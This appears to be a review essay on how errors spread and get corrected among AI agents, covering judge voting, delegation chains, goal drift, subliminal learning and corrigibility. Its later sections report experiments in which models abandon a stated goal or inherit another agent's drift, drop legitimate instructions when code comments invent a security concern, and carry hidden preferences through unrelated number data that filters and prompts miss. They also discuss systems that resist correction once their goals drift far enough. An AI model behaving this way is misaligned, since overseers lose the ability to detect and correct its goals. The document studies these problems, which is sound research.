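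Shared errors matter when models grade one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Panels of judges only partly reduce the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

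A committee can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 90.5%, the average was about 75%, and a majority vote scored 84.3%. The vote would have scored about 98% if errors had been independent, but it fell short because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. A few questions unfairly referred to documents the models had not received, but there were too few of these to explain the gap.

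The Fermi study supports the same conclusion. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model.

Better ways of counting votes can recover some of the loss. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images, and found that together they were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family one combined vote corrected roughly a quarter of these errors. A classifier trained to choose among the proposed answers was 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate overall than a vote weighted by each model's accuracy.

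Li and Hai instead changed the number of votes needed to accept an item. If accepting a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one, the best rule is stricter than a simple majority. Choosing the rule to suit the harm from each error and the measured correlations reduced losses by 15.7%. Most of that reduction came from accounting for the harm, and less than a fifth from modelling the correlations.

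### Different prompts for the same model

A cheaper option is to ask one model to approach the problem in several ways. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this on AIMO 3, a contest with 50 olympiad-level maths problems, using a vote among eight attempts to choose each answer. With identical prompts, gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures, in which some attempts had to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first, scored 40, 40 and 38.

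Scores varied by about 1.7 problems between identical runs, so one run of each mixture makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Changing the model mattered far more, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved only 31 problems with the same number of attempts.

Nitarach argues that random sampling had already made the errors independent, leaving nothing for the prompts to improve. The calculation doesn't support this, because it estimates the correlation separately for each problem and uses the same N votes to set the average. This always gives −1/(N − 1) when some votes are right and some wrong. A simpler explanation is that the new prompts were weaker. Every alternative prompt tested had an average score below 39.3 when all eight attempts used it.

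### Debate

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models this as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. In this model, discussion moves agents neither towards the right answer nor away from it on average, so any improvement over a single agent comes from the vote.

In the paper's experiments, individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly flat or fell. For agents using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell over five rounds from 49.4% to 40.5% on a test of formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K. On commonsense questions, it rose slightly, from 82.3% to 83.4%.

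Debate can also create agreement without improving the answers. In the Fermi study, three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone made about the same small improvement, and their answers did not converge. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among agents that have not seen one another's answers.

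Existing reliability theory does not cover debate well. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies coding theory to networks in which a message may be missing but is never wrong. It notes that debate does not fit this model because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Tests, proof checkers and other outside checks

An outside check changes the threshold. If a check accepts right answers and rejects all wrong ones, one right attempt is enough, however many wrong attempts agree with one another. N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p then solve the problem with probability

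1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of 50 independent attempts will be right 99.5% of the time. A vote among those attempts would usually fail if one wrong answer were more common than the right one. In the AIMO contest, 20 attempts at each problem by gpt-oss-120b included a right answer for about 45.5 problems on average, while the best score from voting was 42. Nitarach suggests that a checker could close part of this gap but did not test one.

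Bay and Yearick point out that sound checks exist in only a few fields. A proof assistant can verify every step of a formal proof, and software can compare a numerical answer with a known result. Program tests are less certain, because a faulty program may pass all of them.

Suppose a system keeps generating answers until one passes, and the check accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass is right with probability

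p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 10% and f is 1%, this is 92%. If p is 0.1%, it falls to 9%, so on very hard problems most of the answers that pass even a good check are wrong. More attempts don't help, because they also give wrong answers more chances to pass.

A fallible check can also replace a vote's right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts rescues (wrong answers made right) and regressions (right answers made wrong). Suppose a vote is right 90% of the time, and a checker corrects half of its errors but also makes 5% of its right answers wrong. For every 100 answers, the checker produces 5 rescues and 4.5 regressions, so accuracy rises only to 90.5%. In the paper's tests with programs that the system ran, rules with similar gains in accuracy had different numbers of regressions. Using a second model to overrule the vote could improve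 on a weaker model, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

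## Whether layers of AI delegation have an error threshold

Voting needs several answers to the same question, but an AI agent that delegates usually splits a task into parts and sends each part, with a written brief, to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent returns a result and may delegate in turn. Each such exchange is a delegation layer. Stacked layers have an error threshold like von Neumann's only if several agents do the same work and a later step compares their results. Otherwise, errors accumulate with depth, or the error rate levels off at a value that depends on how often later layers repair errors.

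### The theorem's parts in a chain of agents

| Part of a threshold theorem | Counterpart in delegation | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One model call, or one agent's work on its brief | Error rates vary greatly between tasks |
| Redundant copies | Several agents with the same brief | Subagents usually get different briefs |
| Restoring step | A vote, test or review that replaces wrong results | The reviewer may see only a summary of the work |
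| Known correct value | The result that the original request calls for | Many results may be acceptable, and lower layers may never see the request |

The lack of redundant copies matters most. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) contrasts trees of agents with the circuits that Evans and Schulman studied. The inputs to a majority gate are copies of one bit, so a larger fan-in corrects more errors. In a tree of agents, one subagent might read a company's contracts and another its invoices. Neither can correct the other, and the final answer needs both. If ten agents do ten different subtasks and each is wrong 1% of the time, at least one result is wrong 9.6% of the time. If three agents did the same subtask and voted, the majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

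### How much reaches the top of a tree

He's model counts findings, such as a retrieved fact or a test result, that must survive until an agent writes the final answer. An agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability C/b^a, where C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone and a measures how quickly that chance falls as b grows. A single agent that handles all N findings keeps C × N^(1−a) of them on average.

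Now arrange the agents in k tiers, so that each receives only b = N^(1/k) items. A finding has to survive k summaries, which happens with probability (C/b^a)^k. Since b^k is N, this equals C^k/N^a. Each agent has a lighter load, but the crowding penalty applies k times and comes to the same total, while every extra tier adds another factor of C. Agents also have to understand their briefs, which they do with probability μ. The expected number of findings that reach the top is

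C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−a).

He estimated these constants from recorded runs. In 550 cases, a research agent's web search returned a single result, and the agent's next message mentioned that result 57.1% of the time, so C is 0.571. Results that arrived in a fuller context were less likely to be used, which gives an a of 0.34. For μ, He took 1,012 multi-agent runs with labelled failures and measured how misunderstandings increased with the number of briefs. About one brief in 16 was misunderstood, so μ is 0.939. Each extra tier multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. Two tiers deliver about 54% of what one agent would, and three deliver 29%.

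Extra tiers also help by reducing the number of items that enter the top agent's context. That context lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it stays there. The table applies He's formulas to 1,000 findings and assumes that 2% of the items entering the top agent's context are wrong.

| Tiers | Items per agent | Findings that reach the top | Chance that no error enters the top agent's context |
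|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55 | 0.0000002% |
| 2 | 32 | 29 | 53% |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 82% |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 89% |

He multiplies the last two columns to find the best depth, which is two tiers here and three for 10,000 findings. The product underrates single agents because it treats any error in the top agent's context as fatal.

The 54% figure probably also overstates the loss. The agent may have ignored some search results because they were useless, and a subagent's report differs from a search result. The estimate of μ relies mostly on one software framework, and the model treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss. However, extra tiers still can't increase the yield as long as the power law holds and C is no greater than 1. The formula has no threshold, since the share of findings that survives falls with every tier.

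Deep delegation trees are also rare so far. Of 7,244 coding-agent sessions that He examined, 7.8% used a subagent, and none of those subagents delegated further.

### A model with two rates

Findings can only get lost in He's model, but later layers may also repair mistakes. A simple illustration follows a task that is either right or wrong. Each layer spoils a right task with probability ε and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If the task is wrong with probability e before a layer, then afterwards it is wrong with probability

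e* = ε(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = ε + (1 − ε − r)e.

e stays constant at ε/(ε + r), and each layer multiplies its distance from that value by 1 − ε − r. With ε at 5% and a task that starts out right, e changes as follows.

| Repair rate r | Wrong after 3 layers | Wrong after 10 layers | Wrong after 100 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 38% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 13% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
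| 50% | 8% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If r is constant and above zero, the error rate stays below 100% at every depth, and it does not change suddenly at any value of ε. Halving ε lowers the limit exactly as much as doubling r.

Majority voting has a threshold because its repair rate falls as errors become more common. Below that threshold, redundancy can make errors as rare as the designer likes. In the two-rate model, however, the error rate settles at its limit no matter how many layers there are. If a task has 50 independent parts and each is wrong 9% of the time, all 50 are right in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

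Keeping r well above zero is also hard. Suppose the user wants one of two equally likely things, and each layer sees only its brief. A layer can't tell a right brief from a wrong one, so it changes both equally often, and r equals ε. The chain is then equivalent to von Neumann's line of relays, and the error rate settles at 50%. With more than two possible aims, a random change to a wrong brief is even less likely to correct it. A layer can use general knowledge to catch a brief that makes no sense, but to catch one that is sensible and wrong, it needs information about the original aim that did not pass through the faulty layer, such as the user's own words, the source files or a test written in advance.

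### Damage from repeated edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when a model edits the same documents many times. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to crystallography. Every edit has an inverse, and an edit followed by its inverse is one round trip, so ten round trips make 20 edits. In one example, the model splits a ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would recover the original, so software can score the damage by comparing the two versions.

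The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score at a constant rate of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

These three models lost 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models in the test lost an average of 50%. The damage slowed over time, probably because some content is easy to preserve and the fragile parts break first. Repair, which would explain the slowdown in the two-rate model, is less likely because each session had only the current documents and no copy of the original.

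Results varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code almost without loss, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Basic tools for reading files and running code lowered the scores of four models by an average of 6 points. The test dates from April 2026, and newer models or better tools may do less damage.

Short tests were a poor guide to long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64% after 20. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) identifies one reason why short chains can look safe. In chains of four tool calls, six of one model's seven errors came at the final step, so there were no later steps for them to affect. In chains of six, the same model's errors clearly spread. Another model made no errors in 298 steps, so the tasks were too easy to measure how its errors would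 spread.

### How often agents repair errors

Agents repair many of their own errors while they still have direct access to the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

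Recovering from only some errors did not seem to help. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The recovery rates also don't measure r for a delegation layer, because each agent could see the user's goal and the effects of its own actions throughout.

Delegation loses some of this information. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents with pairs in which one agent directs the search and another carries it out. On questions where a website refused access to a page, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% when the agent in charge had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. The agent in charge receives only the other agent's final response, so it may never learn that a page failed to load. The gap may have other causes too, since websites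 did not refuse access on the same questions in each setup.

*OrchestraBench* (2026) ran a cleaner test by planting one error in the first stage of pipelines with three to seven stages, all run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A failed tool call never affected later stages, because the agent redid the calculation without the tool. Three other kinds of error, including conflicting outputs and misleading context, corrupted every later stage that the test counted.

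An ambiguous brief corrupted roughly 70% of the later stages, whatever the pipeline's length. This doesn't fit a constant repair rate r. If every stage repaired 30% of the wrong inputs it received, an average of 1.9 of the five later stages in the longest pipelines would be wrong, but the measured average was 3.7. The agents seem to have resolved the ambiguity either early or not at all. Extra layers add little chance of repairing errors like these.

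In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents usually responded by changing the next action but keeping the false belief behind it, and no response removed the error completely. In ten runs, a manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often repair succeeds.

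Models can also detect errors without correcting them. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied debates and self-review among models without extended reasoning. When an agent changed an answer it had received, the new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. With gpt-4.1, average accuracy on two of three tests barely changed over five rounds of debate, although 21% to 33% of the revisions ended in a right answer. This suggests that the agents replaced about as many right answers with wrong ones as they corrected, even though the paper reports that few revisions started from a right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found a similar gap in an older model, GPT-3.5, which detected 82% of its errors on maths problems but corrected only 27%.

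One result favours delegation. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same wrong claim either as part of their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In ten of 12 settings, attributing the claim to at least one of these outside sources clearly raised the rate at which the model openly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A subagent's report also comes from outside, so the receiving agent may be more willing to question it than its own reasoning. But each setting had only 30 cases, and final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A single instruction to trust the claim also removed the models' resistance to it.

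### When errors spread like an infection

The two-rate model follows one task down a chain. In a group whose members read one another's messages, one error can cause several more, and models of this process do have a threshold. Suppose each wrong agent leads an average of R others to adopt its error before it recovers. One error then leads to an average of R errors in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the total averages 1/(1 − R), which is 2 errors when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the error can keep spreading until few agents are left to adopt it.

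This threshold is a limit on how much errors spread, whereas a fault-tolerance threshold is a limit on how often they arise. Keeping R below 1 limits the damage from each fault, but the total damage still grows in proportion to the number of faults.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a contagion model to errors planted in groups of agents. In each round, an agent that reads a wrong message adopts the error with probability β, and a wrong agent recovers with probability r. If every agent reads d others, the error initially spreads when dβ exceeds r. In the paper's main version of the model, the fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on the network, and r ranged from 0 to 0.025. With so little recovery, almost any exchange of messages is above this threshold.

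For irregular networks, the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom) replaces d. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so the condition predicts no growth. But one error can still reach every agent further down the chain, which makes the condition a poor guide to one-way delegation.

Accurate voting can require more links between agents than containing errors allows. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. A majority vote reaches 90% accuracy only if every agent hears from at least 16 others. If a wrong agent passes on its error an average of 0.04 times per link, 16 links give an R of 0.64, which is safe. At 0.08 times per link, R is 1.28, and no network is both accurate enough and safe.

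Niu and colleagues also gave a false claim to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3. About a third of that agent's neighbours adopted the claim, which is an average of 0.67 adopters when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. The last two averages are above 1, but in the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, only about 1.7 of the five other agents in those groups adopted the claim. The claim hardly spread beyond the first agent's neighbours, and a group of six is too small to test the threshold.

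*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies the same idea to code. Two changes to a program are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file, and a fault in one may spread to the other. Russo used records of 33,105 changes written by coding agents to calculate how often faults would have to cross these links to keep spreading. In 13 projects, which contained 42.5% of the changes, this threshold was below one link in 20. How often faults actually cross is unknown, so these projects may or may not be above the threshold.

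A more recent model, presented in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), needs no threshold. It measures how each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combines these responses along the workflow. The model ranked systems by their susceptibility to planted errors with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Giving retrieved documents to the agent it identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval. This gain fits the argument that repairing errors requires information from outside the chain.

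### Checks and votes between layers

The way agents are organized affects how many errors survive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system, using the same tools and computing budgets. Systems that only combined the results of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times. A central coordinator that checked results before combining them reduced this to 4.4 times. To act as a restoring step, the check would have to bring the factor below 1.

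*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that splitting a task into n independent subtasks can multiply the probability of failure by at most n. By that limit, a factor of 17.2 would take at least 18 subtasks, so with fewer agents, either independent errors can't fully explain the factor or the two papers measure different things. The multi-agent systems' performance relative to a single agent depended heavily on the task, ranging from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on sequential planning.

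In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed voting on every delegated step, which none of these systems does. He wanted to build a capable agent from many calls to a weaker one, and saw that this would multiply the chance of a bad decision. His remedy, reliability amplification, samples three agents for each decision. They discuss the problem, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals they approve of. If one agent is bad, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognize each other's proposals as good.

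This could create a threshold. Suppose a decision depends on ten delegated steps, each with a small error rate ε, and one bad step spoils it. The decision is then bad with a probability of about 10ε. If three independent teams each do the whole job and vote, the result is bad only when at least two teams fail, and the probability of that is about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². This is less than ε when ε is below about 0.3%. An error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one level of delegation and 0.003% after two, while an error rate of 1% rises to 2.6% and then 13%. Below the threshold, the factor by which the error rate falls squares at every level, as it does with nested quantum codes, but each level multiplies the number of calls by 30.

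Christiano listed several reasons why agents are harder to combine than gates. Good answers may differ. If agents pick at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and can't recognize one another's good answers as good, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1%. On long tasks, three agents may propose different first steps, each part of a plan that only its author understands. Once the group picks one, the other two agents can't take over if its author fails, so the agents would have to develop a shared plan first. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could also sway the vote.

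The proposal also assumes that an agent becomes faulty at random, regardless of its instructions. MAKER's steps came close to meeting this condition, but voting would fail if the instructions misled most copies of a model in the same way.

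## Whether errors in intent and values can be corrected like bits

Redundancy can repair a goal that changes as agents pass it on if a later agent can compare what it received with the original. If the goal was wrong when the user first stated it, every copy contains the same mistake and redundancy doesn't help. In experiments, recent models rarely abandoned a stated goal under direct pressure, but many abandoned it after reading the record of another agent that had drifted from its goal. For goals that were misstated from the start, the main proposal is to build AI systems that help people correct them. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would keep improving or would retain the errors that nobody notices.

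### What a code needs

An error-correcting code needs a set of valid messages, enough distance between them, redundancy that the sender adds before the noise, and a decoder that knows the set. For example, if almost every ten-digit sequence is somebody's phone number, one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger, with no sign of an error. Adding an eleventh digit that makes the sum of all the digits a multiple of ten puts valid messages at least two digits apart, so the receiver can detect one wrong digit but can't tell which it is. Sending the original number three times puts valid messages at least three digits apart, so the receiver can correct any single error.

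Goals fit this scheme only partly. "Cut costs by 20%" and "cut costs by 20% without dismissing anyone" are both sensible instructions, so an agent that receives the first can't tell that a clause is missing. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two goals. Losing a clause may change nothing or ruin the project, whatever its length. The decoder is a language model, which has to determine whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing.

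A user can add redundancy to a written goal before handing it over, but can't do the same for the values behind it. No exact original of those values exists outside people's heads, and writing them down can already introduce errors.

### A garbled goal and a misstated one

Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the cost of customer support by 20% without making customers wait longer. The agent briefs a second agent, which briefs a third, and so on through five briefs. One brief says only to cut costs by 20%, so the last agent closes the night shift, and waiting times double. This is a transmission error, because the right instruction existed and comparing the brief with it would have revealed the missing clause.

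Now suppose every brief contains the full instruction. The last agent cuts costs and keeps waiting times short by ending every call after three minutes. The manager wanted customers to get their problems solved but hadn't thought to say so. This is a source error. Every brief matches the original instruction, so comparing the layers can't reveal it.

If each brief drops the clause 5% of the time, the clause survives all five briefs 77% of the time. Sending the manager's own words to every layer stops one agent's omission from affecting the next, so the last agent goes wrong only if it overlooks the clause. If that also happens 5% of the time, a majority vote among three independent readers reduces the error rate to 0.7%.

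But if the manager's instruction omits something important 10% of the time, the result is wrong 14.5% of the time with one reader and 10.7% with three. The omission is a common-cause fault, so adding readers cannot bring the error rate below 10%.

### Ways to check a goal

Sending the original instruction to every layer adds little overhead, but the instruction also has to stay in each agent's context. Agents on long tasks often compress their context to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how this can silently erase safety constraints. The compression keeps what seems relevant to the task, and a constraint may not seem relevant until the agent violates it. Software could avoid this by storing the constraints separately and adding them back after each compression.

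A written specification or constitution, which describes how a model should behave in general, gives all the agents a common reference copy. It can settle questions that a brief doesn't mention, such as whether an agent may mislead customers to shorten calls. But any mistake in it affects every agent that relies on it.

Several statements of the same aim can expose a source error if people write them independently. The manager could describe some outcomes that would count as failure and ask the head of support to write a separate version of the goal. If each forgets about unsolved problems 10% of the time, both forget 1% of the time when their oversights are independent, and up to 10% when they are not. Colleagues who read the same performance reports probably share some blind spots. When the two versions disagree, the agent learns that something is wrong but not which version is right, like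 the receiver who finds that the digits of a phone number don't add up.

The agent can then ask its principal, the manager it works for. The answer to a question such as "May I end calls before the problem is solved?" gives the agent information that no brief contained. Asking takes the manager's time, and it works only if the agent recognizes that the manager would care about the choice.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

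Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report*, using models that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received emails and news articles that favored a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to change goals. The drift score is the share of the budget that went into stocks that suited the original goal in a run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

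With a plain statement of the goal, the four models had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a reminder that the stated goal was their only one reduced drift significantly in every case.

The reminder was less effective when the prompt told the models to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters and drifted only minimally in failing to sell the wrong ones.

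To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When the models' earlier replies were replaced with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seem to have continued whatever pattern their context contained, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. If the conclusion is right, dozens of examples of different behaviour outweigh one statement of the goal, and a decoder that follows the majority picks the wrong goal.

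### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models, testing two of them with reasoning mode both on and off. All five kept almost perfectly to the goal of maximizing profit under 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The system prompt still stated the right goal.

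Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse over the next ten quarters. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, where the goal had changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The models that failed put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

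These models had access to the original instruction, so a reference copy is not enough if the decoder gives it too little weight. The instruction's wording was also part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A general tendency to obey the system prompt did not predict resistance to drift. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most susceptible to inherited drift.

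The effect depends on the setting. When the task was to order a queue of hospital patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The main takeover test relied on a single drifted run, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Inherited drift makes it harder for one agent to check another. A reviewer needs enough information to find a mistake, but seeing the full record of the other agent's work may lead the reviewer to repeat it. Giving the reviewer only the original request and the finished work might help, though Menon and colleagues did not test this.

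Drift can also favour some values over others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to act against those values. Code comments were enough to trigger the drift, so anyone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to override a legitimate instruction.

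Monitoring for drift is difficult because each step may look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a separate steering agent that learns to detect and correct drift as the work proceeds. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that established methods assume a stable objective, which agents may not have. They therefore want some testing to continue after deployment. Any such monitor must distinguish drift from sensible adaptation, since a good agent also changes its plans when circumstances change.

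### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Models can also pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student", a copy of the same base model, on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts. Replications such as *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) include a control student trained on data from a model given no such instruction.

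Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how far a preference can pass from model to model in this way. They trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls. Each copy produced 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, and that copy produced the data for the next generation.

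When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers always named the owl. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation. Every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, so it could inherit only what the numbers carried. Vo and colleagues left open whether the preference would grow if training continued on the same model instead.

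The preference could also be present without showing. When the researchers removed the model's usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 answers. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding this difference to the original model made it name the owl in up to 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A test of behaviour under one prompt can therefore miss a preference that appears under another.

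An error-correcting code can't catch this kind of error, because it detects damage only when a valid message becomes invalid. Here every message is a valid list of numbers, and a filter that checks the content finds nothing to remove. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when those sentences contradict the preference.

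Transmission through numbers usually fails when the student and teacher have different base models. But Vo and colleagues cite later work in which models passed a preference to models with different architectures through ordinary language.

It is unclear how common the effect is in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and reports that it disappeared when training adjusted all of the model's weights. Vo and colleagues used a form of LoRA. They also chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the percentages may not be typical.

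### Near misses that look valid

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that human values have several components, and that losing just one of certain components would make the future almost worthless. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares such a near miss to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone who is 90% like your friend.

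Fragile values are like phone numbers, in that one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. Phone numbers can still be transmitted reliably because engineers can add as much redundancy as they need, and values could be transmitted just as safely if someone had written them down exactly. Fragility therefore matters mainly for source errors, where no exact version exists to copy.

It also makes those errors hard to notice. A mind without boredom would see nothing wrong with another mind's plan to repeat one experience, so it would be useless as a checker. Measurements inside models don't yet provide the missing measure of distance between values. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a student model acquires one colour preference, it often acquires related ones too, so some preferences are closer together than others. But this closeness reflects how models represent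 colours, and is a poor guide to how much harm a change in values would do.

Yudkowsky adds that lost values would not return, because nothing would be left that wanted them back. In threshold-theorem terms, there would be no restoring step. He claims that more than one possible small error would be fatal, not that every one would. His argument is strongest for a goal system that shapes the future without further correction. If people can still notice the flaw and change the system, a small error may be survivable.

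### Corrigibility as a restoring step

An AI system is corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in it, including mistakes in its goals. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a sufficiently corrigible system would become more corrigible over time. Most agents want their successors to share their preferences, so a distorted preference persists from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows the overseer would want the next version to know them better. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many imperfect starting points lead towards acceptable outcomes.

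A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose someone could measure the distance x between a system's goals and its overseer's. In each new version, correction removes a fraction c of the existing error, and development adds one unit of new error:

x* = (1 − c)x + 1.

The error settles at 1/c. Suppose also that the edge of the basin is at five units, and that a system beyond it resists correction. If c is 50%, the error settles at two units, and the system stays correctable. If c is 10%, the error grows towards ten units and passes five in the seventh version. The system stays in the basin only if correction removes at least 20% of the error each time.

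Christiano gave no such numbers and described his account as informal. He accepted that some small changes could push a system out of the basin, and that a system that learns corrigibility from training could still fail to apply it reliably. If an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference between their values gives it a reason to resist. The same problem arises in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's values, if the inference is slightly wrong.

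### Errors that correction misses

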